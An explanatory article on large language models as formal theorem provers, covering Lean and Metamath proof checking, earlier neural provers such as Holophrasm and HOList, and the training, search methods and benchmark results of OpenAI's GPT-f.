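# Large language models as formal theorem provers, from GPT-f to current systems

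## Formal proofs, proof assistants and what a language model must write

A formal theorem prover is a computer program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, whose rules are so exact that another program can check every step. Researchers have worked on such provers since the 1950s, and since 2020 a growing number have been built around a large language model. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes an early one, GPT-f, built at OpenAI to write proofs in the formal language Metamath. By 2026 mathematicians were using language models to check their own research. Taylor (2026), a mathematician who works in analysis, reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that in February and March 2026 he and a collaborator put two of their joint papers into the formal language Lean within a month, and that more than a dozen colleagues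 in his field have since done the same.

An ordinary proof is written for a trained reader, who fills in the steps it leaves out. Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*, give an example from linear algebra. Suppose a linear map f multiplies a nonzero vector x by μ and a nonzero vector y by a different number ν. Then x and y are linearly independent, meaning that ax + by = 0 only when a and b are both zero. The paper proof applies f to this equation to get μax + νby = 0, then subtracts ν times the original equation. This gives (μ − ν)ax = 0, so a = 0. For b, it says only that the same argument works with x and y swapped, which any mathematician would accept. A formal proof cannot leave such steps to the reader. Every inference must follow by fixed rules from earlier theorems and, in the end, from axioms, the few statements that the system takes as true without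 proof.

People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software that shows the state of an unfinished proof and checks the finished one. The most important proof assistants for language models are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Metamath. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2014, is the most popular among mathematicians.

### Statement, proof and kernel

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, the symbol `:=` and a proof, in that order. The statement gives the objects involved, the hypotheses about them and the conclusion. The statement and proof are separate enough that Avigad and colleagues could weaken the hypotheses of their theorem, from vector spaces to a wider class of structures, without changing a character of the proof. In most work on automated provers, a person supplies the statement and the machine supplies the proof. According to Lean's reference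 manual, a successful check establishes that the statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

Lean's kernel decides whether a proof is valid by checking a long, low-level expression called a proof term. Users rarely write proof terms themselves. They write tactics, which are instructions such as "rewrite the goal with this equation", and each tactic is a small program that constructs a piece of the proof term. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing except check these terms, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel would reject the faulty term. Rocq divides the work in the same way. This design lets a proof assistant grow large and convenient while the code that users have to trust stays small.

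Lean's mathematics rests on three standard axioms in addition to the rules of its logic. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second picks an element from any nonempty collection. The third governs the construction that treats related objects as equal. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a given theorem depends on.

Proofs usually build on theorems that have already been proved, rather than starting from the axioms each time. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, held more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems in November 2024. Two years later, Taylor puts it at over two million lines of code, covering most undergraduate mathematics and much graduate mathematics. A library theorem that a proof step uses is called a premise of that step.

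### A short proof in Lean

The sum of two even integers is even. In Lean the statement, still without a proof, looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) (h₂ : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The names `h₁` and `h₂` are labels for the hypotheses that a is even and that b is even. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning and, if anyone asks for the theorem's axioms, lists an extra one called `sorryAx`, so the gap stays visible. With the cursor at `sorry`, the editor displays the goal, the statement that is still to be proved, after the sign ⊢ and the available hypotheses above it:

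```
a b : ℤ
h₁ : Even a
h₂ : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

A proof replaces `sorry` with tactics. The proof below is adapted from a tutorial by the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024). The comments, which Lean ignores, give the goal after each tactic.

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) (h₂ : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  rw [Even] at *          -- ⊢ ∃ r, a + b = r + r
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := h₁    -- ⊢ ∃ r, a + b = r + r
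  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := h₂    -- ⊢ ∃ r, a + b = r + r
  use s + t               -- ⊢ a + b = s + t + (s + t)
  rw [hs, ht]             -- ⊢ s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)
  ring                    -- no goals
```

Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces `Even` with this definition everywhere, so the goal becomes a + b = r + r for some r. The two `obtain` lines change only the hypotheses. Since a is even, the first can name a number s and record the equation a = s + s as `hs`. The second does the same for b with t and `ht`. Then `use s + t` supplies the number that the goal requires, leaving only an equation to prove. Rewriting with `hs` and `ht` removes a and b from it. Finally `ring`, a tactic that proves equations by the ordinary laws of algebra, closes the goal.

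This proof never has more than one goal at a time, but a tactic can split a goal. If the goal is "p and q", the tactic `apply And.intro` replaces it with two goals, p and q, and each needs its own proof. In general, a proof is therefore a tree, and it is finished when every branch has closed.

Tactics vary widely in how much they do. At one end, `exact t` closes the goal with a fact t that already matches it. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) translates such a step as "The goal is true by t." At the other end, `simp` searches a database of library equations and chains together as many rewrites as it needs. ZIB's tutorial also has a one-line proof of the theorem above, which Lean's search command `exact?` suggests. It cites `Int.even_add`, the library theorem that a sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or both are odd. The proof is easy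 to write for someone who knows that this premise exists and what it is called, but that is hard to know among 160,000 theorems.

### Metamath and its single rule

Metamath has no tactics of this kind. Its only rule is substitution, which takes a theorem from the library and replaces its variables with expressions. The main library's proof of 2 + 2 = 4, Metamath's *Theorem 2p2e4*, takes ten steps. One step applies an earlier theorem that A = B implies (C F A) = (C F B). Substituting 2 for A, (1 + 1) for B, 2 for C and the plus sign for F gives (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)). Other steps use the definitions of 2, 3 and 4, the fact that 1 and 2 are complex numbers, and the associative law.

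In Lean, the tactic `decide` proves 2 + 2 = 4 for the natural numbers by calculation. The comparison is a little unfair because Metamath's theorem is about complex numbers, but Metamath proofs are generally more detailed than Lean proofs. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is about 10 to 20 times as long as the ordinary text it formalises, compared with 1 to 3 times for Lean, Rocq or HOL Light.

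The proof has only ten steps because it reuses earlier theorems. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a post on the Metamath mailing list, the user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) reported the Metamath program's counts for this theorem. It depends on 619 earlier theorems, which have 12,178 steps in total. Written out in full, down to the axioms, the proof would have about 5.9 trillion steps. Mario Carneiro explained on the list that each theorem can be used many times with different substitutions, and writing everything out repeats its whole proof each time, so the length grows exponentially. The same holds for any proof assistant, which is why the choice of premises matters so much.

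Metamath's simplicity has advantages for a language model. A checker for it takes several hundred lines of code. The current goal and the list of theorems proved so far fully describe the state of a proof, whereas the meaning of a line of Lean can depend on notation, definitions and custom tactics from distant files. Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath for these reasons, although its proofs are longer and give a model more chances to make a mistake.

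### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

The kernel checks a proof by following steps that are already written down. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers for Lean, measures how long they take to check all of Mathlib. Its late November 2026 round lists 33.7 minutes for the official kernel and 63 seconds for the fastest independent checker, in processor time at a fixed rate of six billion instructions per second.

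Finding a proof means choosing each step, sometimes from infinitely many options. Polu and Sutskever illustrate this with 3 + 2 = 5. A natural step in Metamath applies the theorem that A = B and B = C together imply A = C. Matching the theorem's conclusion to the goal makes A (3 + 2) and C 5, but B does not appear in the conclusion, so the goal does not determine it. The library's proof uses (4 + 1) for B, which leaves two goals, (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) and (4 + 1) = 5. The second is the definition of 5. Any other expression for B would also be legal, but most do not lead to a proof. With (9 + 9), for example, both new goals are false.

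The line `use s + t` in the Lean proof is the same kind of step. Lean would accept `use s` without error, leaving the goal a + b = s + s, which is false unless t is zero. A prover could work on that goal indefinitely without any hint that the mistake was one step earlier. In the linear algebra example, the prover has to think of subtracting ν times the original equation, when the goal is only that a and b are zero. According to Metamath's own introduction, its contributors found the right substitutions by making "intelligent guesses, that were then verified to work".

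Systematic search handles this badly. Even if some method could cut the options at each goal to thirty, a six-step proof would be one of 729 million possible sequences (30⁶), and research proofs run to thousands of steps. Traditional automation works well where a fixed procedure exists, such as `ring` for algebraic identities, but poorly where a step needs a new expression. Polu and Sutskever proposed that language models could supply those expressions, because such models generate plausible text that is not in the prompt.

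### What a language model contributes

A language model computes probabilities for text. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and for any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a procedure known as sampling. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is the product

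p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are hundreds of millions or more of adjustable numbers. Pre-training adjusts them on a very large body of general text to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning does the same on a smaller, specialised collection, such as goals from Mathlib with the tactics that people used on them. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The language model writes attempts, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. In theorem proving the proof assistant can do the scoring, giving one point for a proof that the kernel accepts and none for any other.

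Proof assistants suit language models because the kernel, the program that checks proofs, rejects wrong guesses automatically. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a correct proof of some theorem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The kernel identifies any correct proof, so nobody has to read the failures. Researchers report such results as pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Without a formal language, a person or a less reliable program would have to find the correct proof among the hundred attempts.

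A prover typically starts with a file like the one above, which contains a theorem statement and `sorry`. In Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted people or programs, this file is the challenge and a second file is the solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check.

A model can write the proof in two ways. In proof search, it writes one tactic at a time and Lean returns the new goal after each, so the model's prompt for the fourth line of the even-number proof would contain ∃ r, a + b = r + r and the equations for a and b. In whole-proof generation, it writes all six lines in one output. It doesn't see the goals shown in the comments above, so it has to work out what goal each tactic will leave.

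## Neural theorem provers before GPT-f, 2016 to 2020

The first neural networks in theorem proving did narrower jobs than writing a proof. Some chose premises for proving a given statement. Others chose which formula an existing automated prover should process next. From about 2018, researchers also trained networks to predict the next tactic in a proof assistant. GPT-f's direct predecessors were two Metamath systems, Holophrasm and MetaGen-IL, which used separate networks to evaluate goals, choose premises and generate substitutions.

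### Automated provers and hammers

An automated prover such as E takes a conjecture and some premises and looks for a proof without human help. Most work in first-order logic, a simpler language than Lean's or Isabelle's. They assume that the conjecture is false, break every statement into clauses, which join simple statements or their negations with "or", and combine clauses until they reach a contradiction. To prove that 12 is even, a prover could start from the rule "x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even", the fact "12 is a multiple of 4" and the assumption "12 is not even". The rule and the assumption give "12 is not a multiple of 4", which contradicts the fact. With a whole library of premises, however, the number of possible clauses grows very quickly.

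A hammer is a tool that connects a proof assistant to automated provers. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) describes Sledgehammer, the hammer for Isabelle, which translates the goal into first-order logic, runs external provers on it and converts any proof they find back into Isabelle tactics. Before the translation, a hammer has to estimate which library theorems are relevant, because the external provers cannot handle all of them. Thor, a later system, combined a hammer with a language model.

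According to *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016), hammers could then prove 40% of the theorems in two large collections: the library of the proof assistant Mizar, and Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. With a perfect choice of premises, the same provers could have proved at least 56%.

### Choosing premises

Alemi and colleagues trained their networks on Mizar's library of 57,917 theorems. One network turns the conjecture into a vector, a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible premise. A third network uses the two vectors to compute the probability that the premise is useful for proving the conjecture. The system computes each theorem's vector only once, which makes it practical to score every earlier theorem in the library. The theorem prover E then received the 16 highest-scoring premises, then the top 32, and so on up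 to 1,024, stopping if it found a proof.

The test set contained 2,742 theorems that automated provers had already proved with some choice of premises, so scores on it are higher than the 40% above. With premises chosen by the best single network, the provers proved 66.4%. An older method, which compares theorems by hand-designed features, reached 65.1%. The two methods succeeded on partly different theorems and together reached 74.25%. Training the network on irrelevant premises that it had ranked too highly raised its score from 61.3% to 66.4%, a larger gain than its 1.3-point lead over the older method.

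These networks took formulas as strings of characters or words. In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) instead represented each formula as a graph. Edges connect a function to its arguments, and a quantifier such as "for all x" to every occurrence of x. All variables carry the same label, since renaming x to y does not change what a formula means. Their network, FormulaNet, predicted whether a statement was useful for proving a conjecture. On HolStep, a dataset of 2.2 million conjecture-statement pairs taken from HOL Light proofs, its accuracy was 90.3%, against 83% for earlier networks and 50% for guessing. When the researchers renamed variables at random, the accuracy of a variant that used variable names and an ordinary syntax tree fell from 89.7% to 82.3%. A basic version of the graph network scored 89.9% with or without the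 renaming.

These percentages measure classification accuracy, not proofs found. FormulaNet also scored 90.0% when it saw only the statement and not the conjecture. In HolStep's training data, only 0.8% of statements are useful for one conjecture and useless for another, so a network can do well by learning what generally useful lemmas look like. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024), later researchers moved on to other graph networks and to fine-tuned language models. LeanDojo brought premise selection to language models that write Lean.

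### Guiding the search inside an automated prover

Premise selection happens once, before the prover starts, while proof guidance happens at every step of the search and so has to be fast as well as accurate. The prover E keeps a set of processed clauses and a set of unprocessed ones. At each step it picks an unprocessed clause, derives everything that follows from it and the processed clauses, and adds the results to the unprocessed set. Picking clauses in a bad order can turn a short search into one that takes years.

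Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, trained networks to estimate the probability that a clause will be part of the finished proof. The networks were slow. The theorem prover E can take hundreds or thousands of steps in the time a network needs to score one clause. When E alternated between the network's choices and its own rules throughout the search, it proved 383 difficult theorems, compared with 458 without the network. E did better when it alternated for the first 20 minutes, then used only its own rules for the last 10 minutes on the clauses collected so far.

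They tested this on 25,361 Mizar theorems that no automated prover had proved before. With the same two methods of choosing premises, the split search proved 1,101 theorems and E's standard rules proved 674. A larger network predicted useful clauses more accurately (81.5% against 80.3%) but proved only 997 theorems because it was slower. All the methods in the paper together proved 1,866, or 7.36%. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026) is a later experimental study of neural clause selection.

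### Predicting tactics in a proof assistant

Another group of systems learned from human-written tactics and built proofs one tactic at a time. They differed mainly in how they filled in a tactic's arguments, such as the name of the theorem to apply.

TacticToe, built for the proof assistant HOL4, learned from earlier proofs without neural networks. It looked up tactics that people had used on similar goals and searched through combinations of them. Because it copied each tactic together with its arguments, it could not use anything that occurred only in the new problem as an argument. *GamePad* (2018), whose authors included Ilya Sutskever, connected Rocq to machine learning software. Its networks produced full proofs only for a simple algebra exercise with two possible tactics. On the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups, they predicted which kind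 of tactic a person had used, but not the complete tactic.

*HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar environment for HOL Light, with 29,462 theorems and a prover called DeepHOL. A network scores 41 tactics for the current goal and ranks library theorems as their arguments. DeepHOL then tries the best combinations, working through the open goals level by level. The best version trained only on human proofs proved 32.65% of 3,225 validation theorems. The researchers then added reinforcement learning. In each round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 random training theorems, and the proofs it found became new training data. This raised the score to 38.9%, compared with 6.1% for HOL Light's built-in first-order prover. Preliminary runs that started without human proofs produced worse models.

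Yang and Deng collected 70,856 Rocq proofs from 123 projects into a dataset called CoqGym. Their model, ASTactic, builds each tactic as a syntax tree, choosing each extension from a grammar of permitted tactics. For `apply H`, it first chooses `apply` and then fills in an available hypothesis or theorem. The tactic is therefore always grammatical, and it can refer to names that never occurred in training. ASTactic proved 12.2% of the test theorems, against 4.9% for Rocq's own automatic tactics. Together with external automated provers it proved 30.0%, so most of those proofs depended on the external provers.

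ASTactic's 12.2% does not mean it is a weaker prover than DeepHOL, because Yang and Deng tested it on whole projects absent from the training data, while DeepHOL's validation theorems came from the same library as its training theorems.

DeepHOL also avoided the harder problem of generating mathematical expressions as tactic arguments. It used only tactics whose arguments are existing theorems. In the Lean proof about even numbers, it could have chosen a step like rewriting with a library theorem, but not `use s + t`.

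### Holophrasm

Metamath's only rule is substitution, so a Metamath prover cannot leave out such steps. Whalen (2016), in *Holophrasm*, calls a variable unconstrained if the goal does not determine what replaces it, like B in the proof of 3 + 2 = 5. About 426,000 of the 1.2 million proof steps in Whalen's training data apply a theorem with at least one unconstrained variable.

Holophrasm uses three recurrent networks, which process a formula one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it as a vector. The relevance network estimates the probability that each library theorem is the right one to apply. The generative network produces expressions for the unconstrained variables symbol by symbol. The payoff network estimates the probability that a goal is provable.

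A search combines their outputs in a tree that alternates between goals and proof steps, and repeatedly passes down the tree from the original theorem. At a goal, it either adds a new proof step or follows an existing one. Among existing steps it follows the step b with the highest value of

x_b / n_b + 0.5 · v_b / n_b + √(log n_a / n_b).

Here n_a and n_b count the visits to the goal and the step, x_b is the total payoff recorded for the step, and v_b measures how highly the relevance and generative networks scored it. The formula favours steps whose subgoals look provable and steps that the networks scored highly, and its last term adds a bonus for rarely visited steps. After choosing a step, the search moves to that step's least promising subgoal, since the step helps only if all its subgoals can be proved. The search tries more steps at a goal as visits to it increase, because an unconstrained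 variable allows infinitely many steps.

Whalen tested Holophrasm on 2,720 theorems from Metamath's main library, with a limit of 10,000 passes or five minutes per attempt. It proved 388 of them, or 14.3%. It proved 45.1% of the 457 test theorems that came from the first 5,000 in the library, which cover its most basic material. Half of its proofs took 17 passes or fewer, so a long search seldom made up for poor suggestions.

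The generative network's suggestions were weaker than the relevance network's. The relevance network ranked the theorem used in the human proof among its top 20 choices 87.4% of the time. The generative network found all the expressions in the human proof only 39.1% of the time with one guess and 57.5% with 20. These figures somewhat understate the generative network's ability, because a different expression can also lead to a proof.

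### MetaGen-IL and synthetic theorems

In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, Wang and Deng (2020) kept Holophrasm's design and gave it more training data. Their generator, MetaGen, works forwards from known theorems. It picks a library theorem, finds existing proofs whose conclusions match that theorem's hypotheses, and joins them into a new theorem with a complete proof. For example, if one proof shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and another shows that x³ > 0 implies x > 0, joining them proves that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1.

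Every theorem made this way is valid, but some are worthless because their hypotheses contradict each other. For example, if the second proof instead derives x > 0 from x = 5, the new theorem assumes both x = 5 and x² = 1. Wang and Deng could not rule out such cases, because checking for contradictions can be as hard as proving theorems in general. They trained the generator to imitate the steps in human proofs, so that its theorems would resemble those people write (the IL in MetaGen-IL stands for imitation learning). The generated theorems ranged from (3 × 1) + (1 + 0) = 1 + 3 to a formula for the sine of a sum of complex numbers.

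The table gives results from the first version of the paper, on the same library and test set that Whalen used. Premise accuracy is how often the right theorem ranked first, and substitution accuracy is the share of correct symbols in the expressions. Both are measured on validation data.

| Human proofs in training | Synthetic theorems added | Premise accuracy | Substitution accuracy | Test theorems proved (of 2,720) |
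|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.3% | 0.01% | 219 |
| none | 300,000 | 51.3% | 31.4% | 357 |
| 10% | none | 62.1% | 58.9% | 452 |
| 10% | 1 million | 62.1% | 66.6% | 475 |
| all | none | 61.5% | 81.6% | 539 |
| all | 10 million | 63.0% | 83.9% | 574 |

Training the premise network on more than a tenth of the human proofs hardly improved it, but substitution accuracy and the number of theorems proved kept rising with more data. The shortage of human proofs therefore mainly limited how well the system could write new expressions. Some of the test theorems were easy, since search with untrained networks proved 219 of them (top row).

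In the first version of their paper, Wang and Deng report that Holophrasm found 539 proofs when retrained on human proofs alone and 574 when synthetic theorems were added. Whalen's original system had found 388. They attribute the larger increase, from 388 to 539, to running the networks on graphics processors, which let the prover do more within the same time limit. The final version of the paper reports 557 proofs without synthetic theorems and 600 with them. Polu and Sutskever report a success rate of 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, close to the rate implied by the first version's 574 proofs. Their own system reached 56.22% with a single, much larger network that wrote the theorem and its substitutions together as text.

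## GPT-f: writing Metamath proof steps as text

GPT-f uses one language model in place of the separate networks in Holophrasm and MetaGen-IL. The model receives a Metamath goal and writes a whole proof step as text. A search program runs the model on one goal after another, and a Metamath checker discards steps that break the rules.

### From library proofs to training text

Polu and Sutskever took about 38,000 theorems from Metamath's main library and split their proofs into about 3 million steps. They set aside two random samples of about 1,000 theorems each. They compared versions of the system on one, the validation set, and ran the finished system once on the other, the test set.

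Each training example consists of the word GOAL, a goal, the word PROOFSTEP, the step that the library's proof takes at that point, and a token that marks the end. After training on many such examples, the model can continue a text that stops after PROOFSTEP. For 3 + 2 = 5, the prompt is:

```
GOAL [[]] |- ( 3 + 2 ) = 5 PROOFSTEP
```

The sign `|-` introduces a statement, and the double square brackets before it hold its hypotheses. This goal has none. A good continuation looks like this (the notes on the right are not part of the text):

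```
[[ |- A = B  |- C = B ]] |- A = C    if A = B and C = B, then A = C
{{ A : ( 3 + 2 ) }}                  determined by the goal
{{ B : ( 4 + 1 ) }}                  not determined by the goal
{{ C : 5 }}                          determined by the goal
```

This is the transitivity step described earlier, with the theorem's second equation reversed. It leaves the goals (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) and 5 = (4 + 1). A step that cites the definition of 5 closes the second. Metamath Proof Explorer's *3p2e5* (2004) proves the first by showing that both sides equal ((3 + 1) + 1). That expression does not occur in the goal either, so the model again has to supply a new one.

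The model writes out the theorem's statement rather than its name. In *GPT-f paper*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Polu (2020) explained that the program looks up the statement in a table of library theorems and rejects the step if the statement is not there. He wrote that statements worked much better than names in training, probably because they resemble the substitutions that follow them. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, noted in the same discussion that such a model might write a useful theorem that the library lacks. The program could then try to prove it as an extra goal. Polu's team was experimenting with this, but the published results do not include it.

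During a search, the model may use only theorems that come before the target in the library. Without this rule, it could prove a theorem from one of its own consequences. Polu estimated that dropping the rule would raise the score by two to three percentage points. The training data has no such restriction, so it can include the statement of a test theorem as a premise in the proof of a later theorem. Wang and Deng, whose data has the same property, argue that this is not training on the test set, because the model sees the statement but not its proof.

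GPT-f is a transformer, like OpenAI's general-purpose language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a transformer predicts a token, it can draw directly on every earlier token, whereas a recurrent network like Holophrasm's has only a running summary of them. The main version of GPT-f has 774 million parameters, which Polu and Sutskever round to 700 million. It has no special components for formulas and breaks them into the same tokens that GPT-3 uses for English. It therefore treats variable names as ordinary text, while FormulaNet ignored them. When a Metamath user asked whether GPT-f did worse on theorems with rarely used variables, Polu had no figures on this.

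### How the search orders its goals

The search keeps a tree of goals and proof steps, and a queue of goals that are still open. At the start, the queue contains only the theorem itself. The program then repeats four actions:

1. It takes the goal with the lowest cost from the queue.
2. It samples 32 proof steps for that goal from the model.
3. It discards duplicates and steps that the checker rejects.
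4. It adds the remaining steps to the tree and their new goals to the queue.

Polu and Sutskever call one such round an expansion and allow 128 of them per search. Each expansion can contribute at most one step to the finished proof, so no proof can have more than 128 steps. The standard evaluation runs four searches per theorem, each from an empty tree, for a total of up to 16,384 sampled steps. Their Python checker can export a finished proof in Metamath's official format so that independent checkers can verify it.

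The cost of a goal is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the steps that led to it:

cost(g) = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₖ.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th step on the path from the theorem to g. Suppose one goal is two steps from the theorem, and those steps had probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Their negative logarithms add up to 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. Another goal is one step from the theorem, and that step had probability 0.1, which gives 2.30. The search expands the deeper goal first, because the model gave the path to it a higher probability (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, against 0.1).

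Each step adds its negative log-probability to a goal's total, and the search expands goals with the lowest total first, so it tends to spread out before it goes deep. Ten consecutive steps with probability 0.5 add up to 6.93, about as much as a single step with probability 0.001. The search therefore tries many short, unlikely chains before it finishes a long chain of reasonable steps. Goals that come from the same step have the same total, and the search expands all of them before any of their descendants.

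### A value function made of one token

The search orders goals by how likely the model was to write the steps that led to them, not by how likely the goals are to have proofs. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the same model to estimate provability as well. They added training examples made up of the word GOAL, a goal, the word OUTCOME and a single letter, which is P if an earlier search proved the goal and N if it did not.

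To evaluate a goal g, the program gives the model the text up to OUTCOME and reads off the probability f(g) of the letter P. This takes one run of the network and no sampling. A proof step helps only if all the goals it leaves are provable, so the value of a goal is a product over the goals that the same step created, including g itself:

V(g) = ∏ f(g′).

If a step leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, both receive the product, 0.27, as their value. A single goal with an estimate of 0.5 then comes before them in the queue, although one of the two looked easier. In this version of the search, V replaces the cost. The product covers only one level of the tree, so a goal keeps its value even if a sibling of its parent looks hopeless.

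The labels come from the system's own searches. A model trained only on proof steps first tries to prove the theorems in the training set, using the cost to guide its search. The program labels every goal it visits, and a proved goal counts as P even if the finished proof does not use it. Polu and Sutskever then retrain the model on proof steps and labeled goals. The steps come from the library's proofs and the proofs the model found, and every goal in the library's proofs also counts as P. The next round of searches uses the new V.

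An N means that the search gave up on a goal, which may still be true, so some of the N labels are wrong. The training program reduces this problem by keeping the P when a goal has both labels. Polu and Sutskever found that overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) did severe damage here, though it was often harmless in ordinary training. They suspect that an overfitted model's estimates for the training theorems are too optimistic and that its searches explore too little, producing poor data for the next round. They stopped each round of training as soon as the error on held-out data began to rise.

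After two rounds, the 774-million-parameter model proved 47.21% of validation theorems, up from 42.56%. When Polu and Sutskever added the newly found proofs to the training data but left out the value function, the model reached 43.15%, so the value function accounts for about four of the 4.65 points gained. In a smaller model with 160 million parameters, the new proofs alone raised the score from 34.79% to 38.34%, and adding the value function raised it to 40.70%.

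### Where the gains came from

The table shows the validation score after each change Polu and Sutskever made. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. One percentage point is about ten theorems.

| Version | Validation theorems proved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, trained only on Metamath | 28.96% | |
| 774 million parameters | 31.58% | 2.62 |
| Pre-training on general web text | 39.61% | 8.03 |
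| Further pre-training on mathematics and code | 42.56% | 2.95 |
| Two rounds of value training | 47.21% | 4.65 |
| 32 searches per theorem, 256 expansions each | 56.50% | 9.29 |

The final system proved 56.22% of the test theorems. This is so close to the validation score that the choices made during development cannot have overfit the validation theorems much.

Pre-training made the largest difference. The general text came from CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages. The mathematical mix was equal parts GitHub code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. Almost three quarters of the gain came from the general text, which contains little mathematics. Pre-training also increased the benefit of a larger model. Going from 160 to 774 million parameters added 2.6 points without pre-training and 7.8 points with pre-training on both kinds of text.

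It is less clear what the model learned from this text. Rute wondered whether it had picked up mathematical terms and matching brackets, or whole proofs. Pre-training on GitHub code alone gave 41.55%, and Polu and Sutskever take the higher score of the full mathematical mix as a sign that the model learned more than syntax. The difference is one point, or about ten theorems, so this is weak evidence, although the small model showed a similar gap. Metamath's proofs are also on public web pages, and Polu and Sutskever do not report checking the pre-training text for test theorems. The web pages print proofs in a different notation from the training examples, which makes copying harder but does not rule it out.

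A model with 1.5 billion parameters, pre-trained in the same way, scored 42.39%, slightly below the 774-million-parameter model. Polu and Sutskever suggest that the difficulty of the validation theorems may not increase smoothly, or that 38,000 theorems may be too few for a larger model to benefit from, but they tested neither explanation.

The last row of the table changes both the number of searches per theorem and the number of expansions per search, but only the number of searches mattered. With four searches per theorem, doubling the expansions from 128 to 256 moved the score from 47.21% to 47.29%. Increasing the number of searches raised it to 51.26% with eight, 54.05% with 16 and 56.50% with 32. This is probably because many failures come from a single step that the model rarely samples. If the model gives the right first step a probability of 1%, that step has about a 28% chance of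 appearing among 32 samples. The chance rises to 72% over four searches and above 99.9% over 32. Longer searches do not help here because each search expands a goal only once.

### The cost of computing

Evaluating the 774-million-parameter model once on the validation set, with four searches per theorem, took about 1,000 hours, or about one hour per theorem, on a V100, a graphics processor Nvidia introduced in 2017. The final setting allows up to 16 times as many sampled steps. Each round of value training took about 20,000 hours because it required searches for the whole training set. Polu estimated that training the model itself took only 500 to 1,000 hours.

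A round of searches cost about $20,000 at Rute's estimate of one dollar per hour. He doubted that anyone outside a large research laboratory could build a comparable system, and noted that the trained DeepHOL could run on his laptop. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers behind HOList, wrote that his group had tried a similar method earlier that year and dropped it because it performed about as well as their existing system but was much more expensive. Polu and Sutskever expected more rounds of value training to raise the score further, and left a cheaper procedure to future work.

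### Learning arithmetic from a few hundred proofs

Metamath has no tactic like Lean's `ring`, so a prover has to carry out long calculations step by step. A proof about the sum of two nine-digit numbers takes 48 steps on average, and one about division takes 93. Metamath's library contains few proofs of this kind, so Polu and Sutskever wrote programs that generate proofs of arithmetic facts and of algebraic identities such as (AA)² = A²AA. They added 400 of these proofs to the training data, about 1% of the total.

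They then tested the 774-million-parameter model on 100 new statements of each kind. The table gives the share it proved.

| Training | Nine-digit addition | Nine-digit division | Algebraic identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated proofs | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| With generated proofs | 76% | 32% | 82% |
| With generated proofs and two rounds of value training | 92% | 47% | 88% |

Polu and Sutskever conclude that the model can learn a new skill from about as many examples as people could write by hand. This is true of the number of proofs, which is 100 for each kind of problem in the table. But the 100 addition proofs contain 4,541 steps and the 100 division proofs more than 10,000, many of them nearly alike, so the model saw far more than 100 examples of individual steps. The low score for division is consistent with the search limit, since a typical division proof needs 93 of the 128 available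 expansions, which leaves little room for mistakes.

The generated proofs also raised this model's validation score, from 40.28% to 42.56%. When Polu and Sutskever increased the generated proofs to 5% of the data, scores fell. After Polu (2020) announced the results in *GPT-f paper*, a message to the Metamath mailing list, the Metamath contributor David Wheeler asked about the drop. Polu answered that generated calculations look too different from the theorems in the library. He expected better results from a model that invents statements similar to the library's and then tries to prove them.

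### Did the model supply new expressions?

GPT-f's proofs contain expressions that their goals do not determine. One theorem in the validation set states that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. The model's first step applied the library theorem that if P implies Q, P implies R, and Q and R together imply S, then P implies S. The goal determines P and S, but the model had to supply Q and R. For Q it wrote that (n − 1)/2 is a natural number, and for R that n = 2 · (n − 1)/2 + 1. In effect it chose m = (n − 1)/2, the same kind of choice as `use s + t` in the Lean proof about even numbers.

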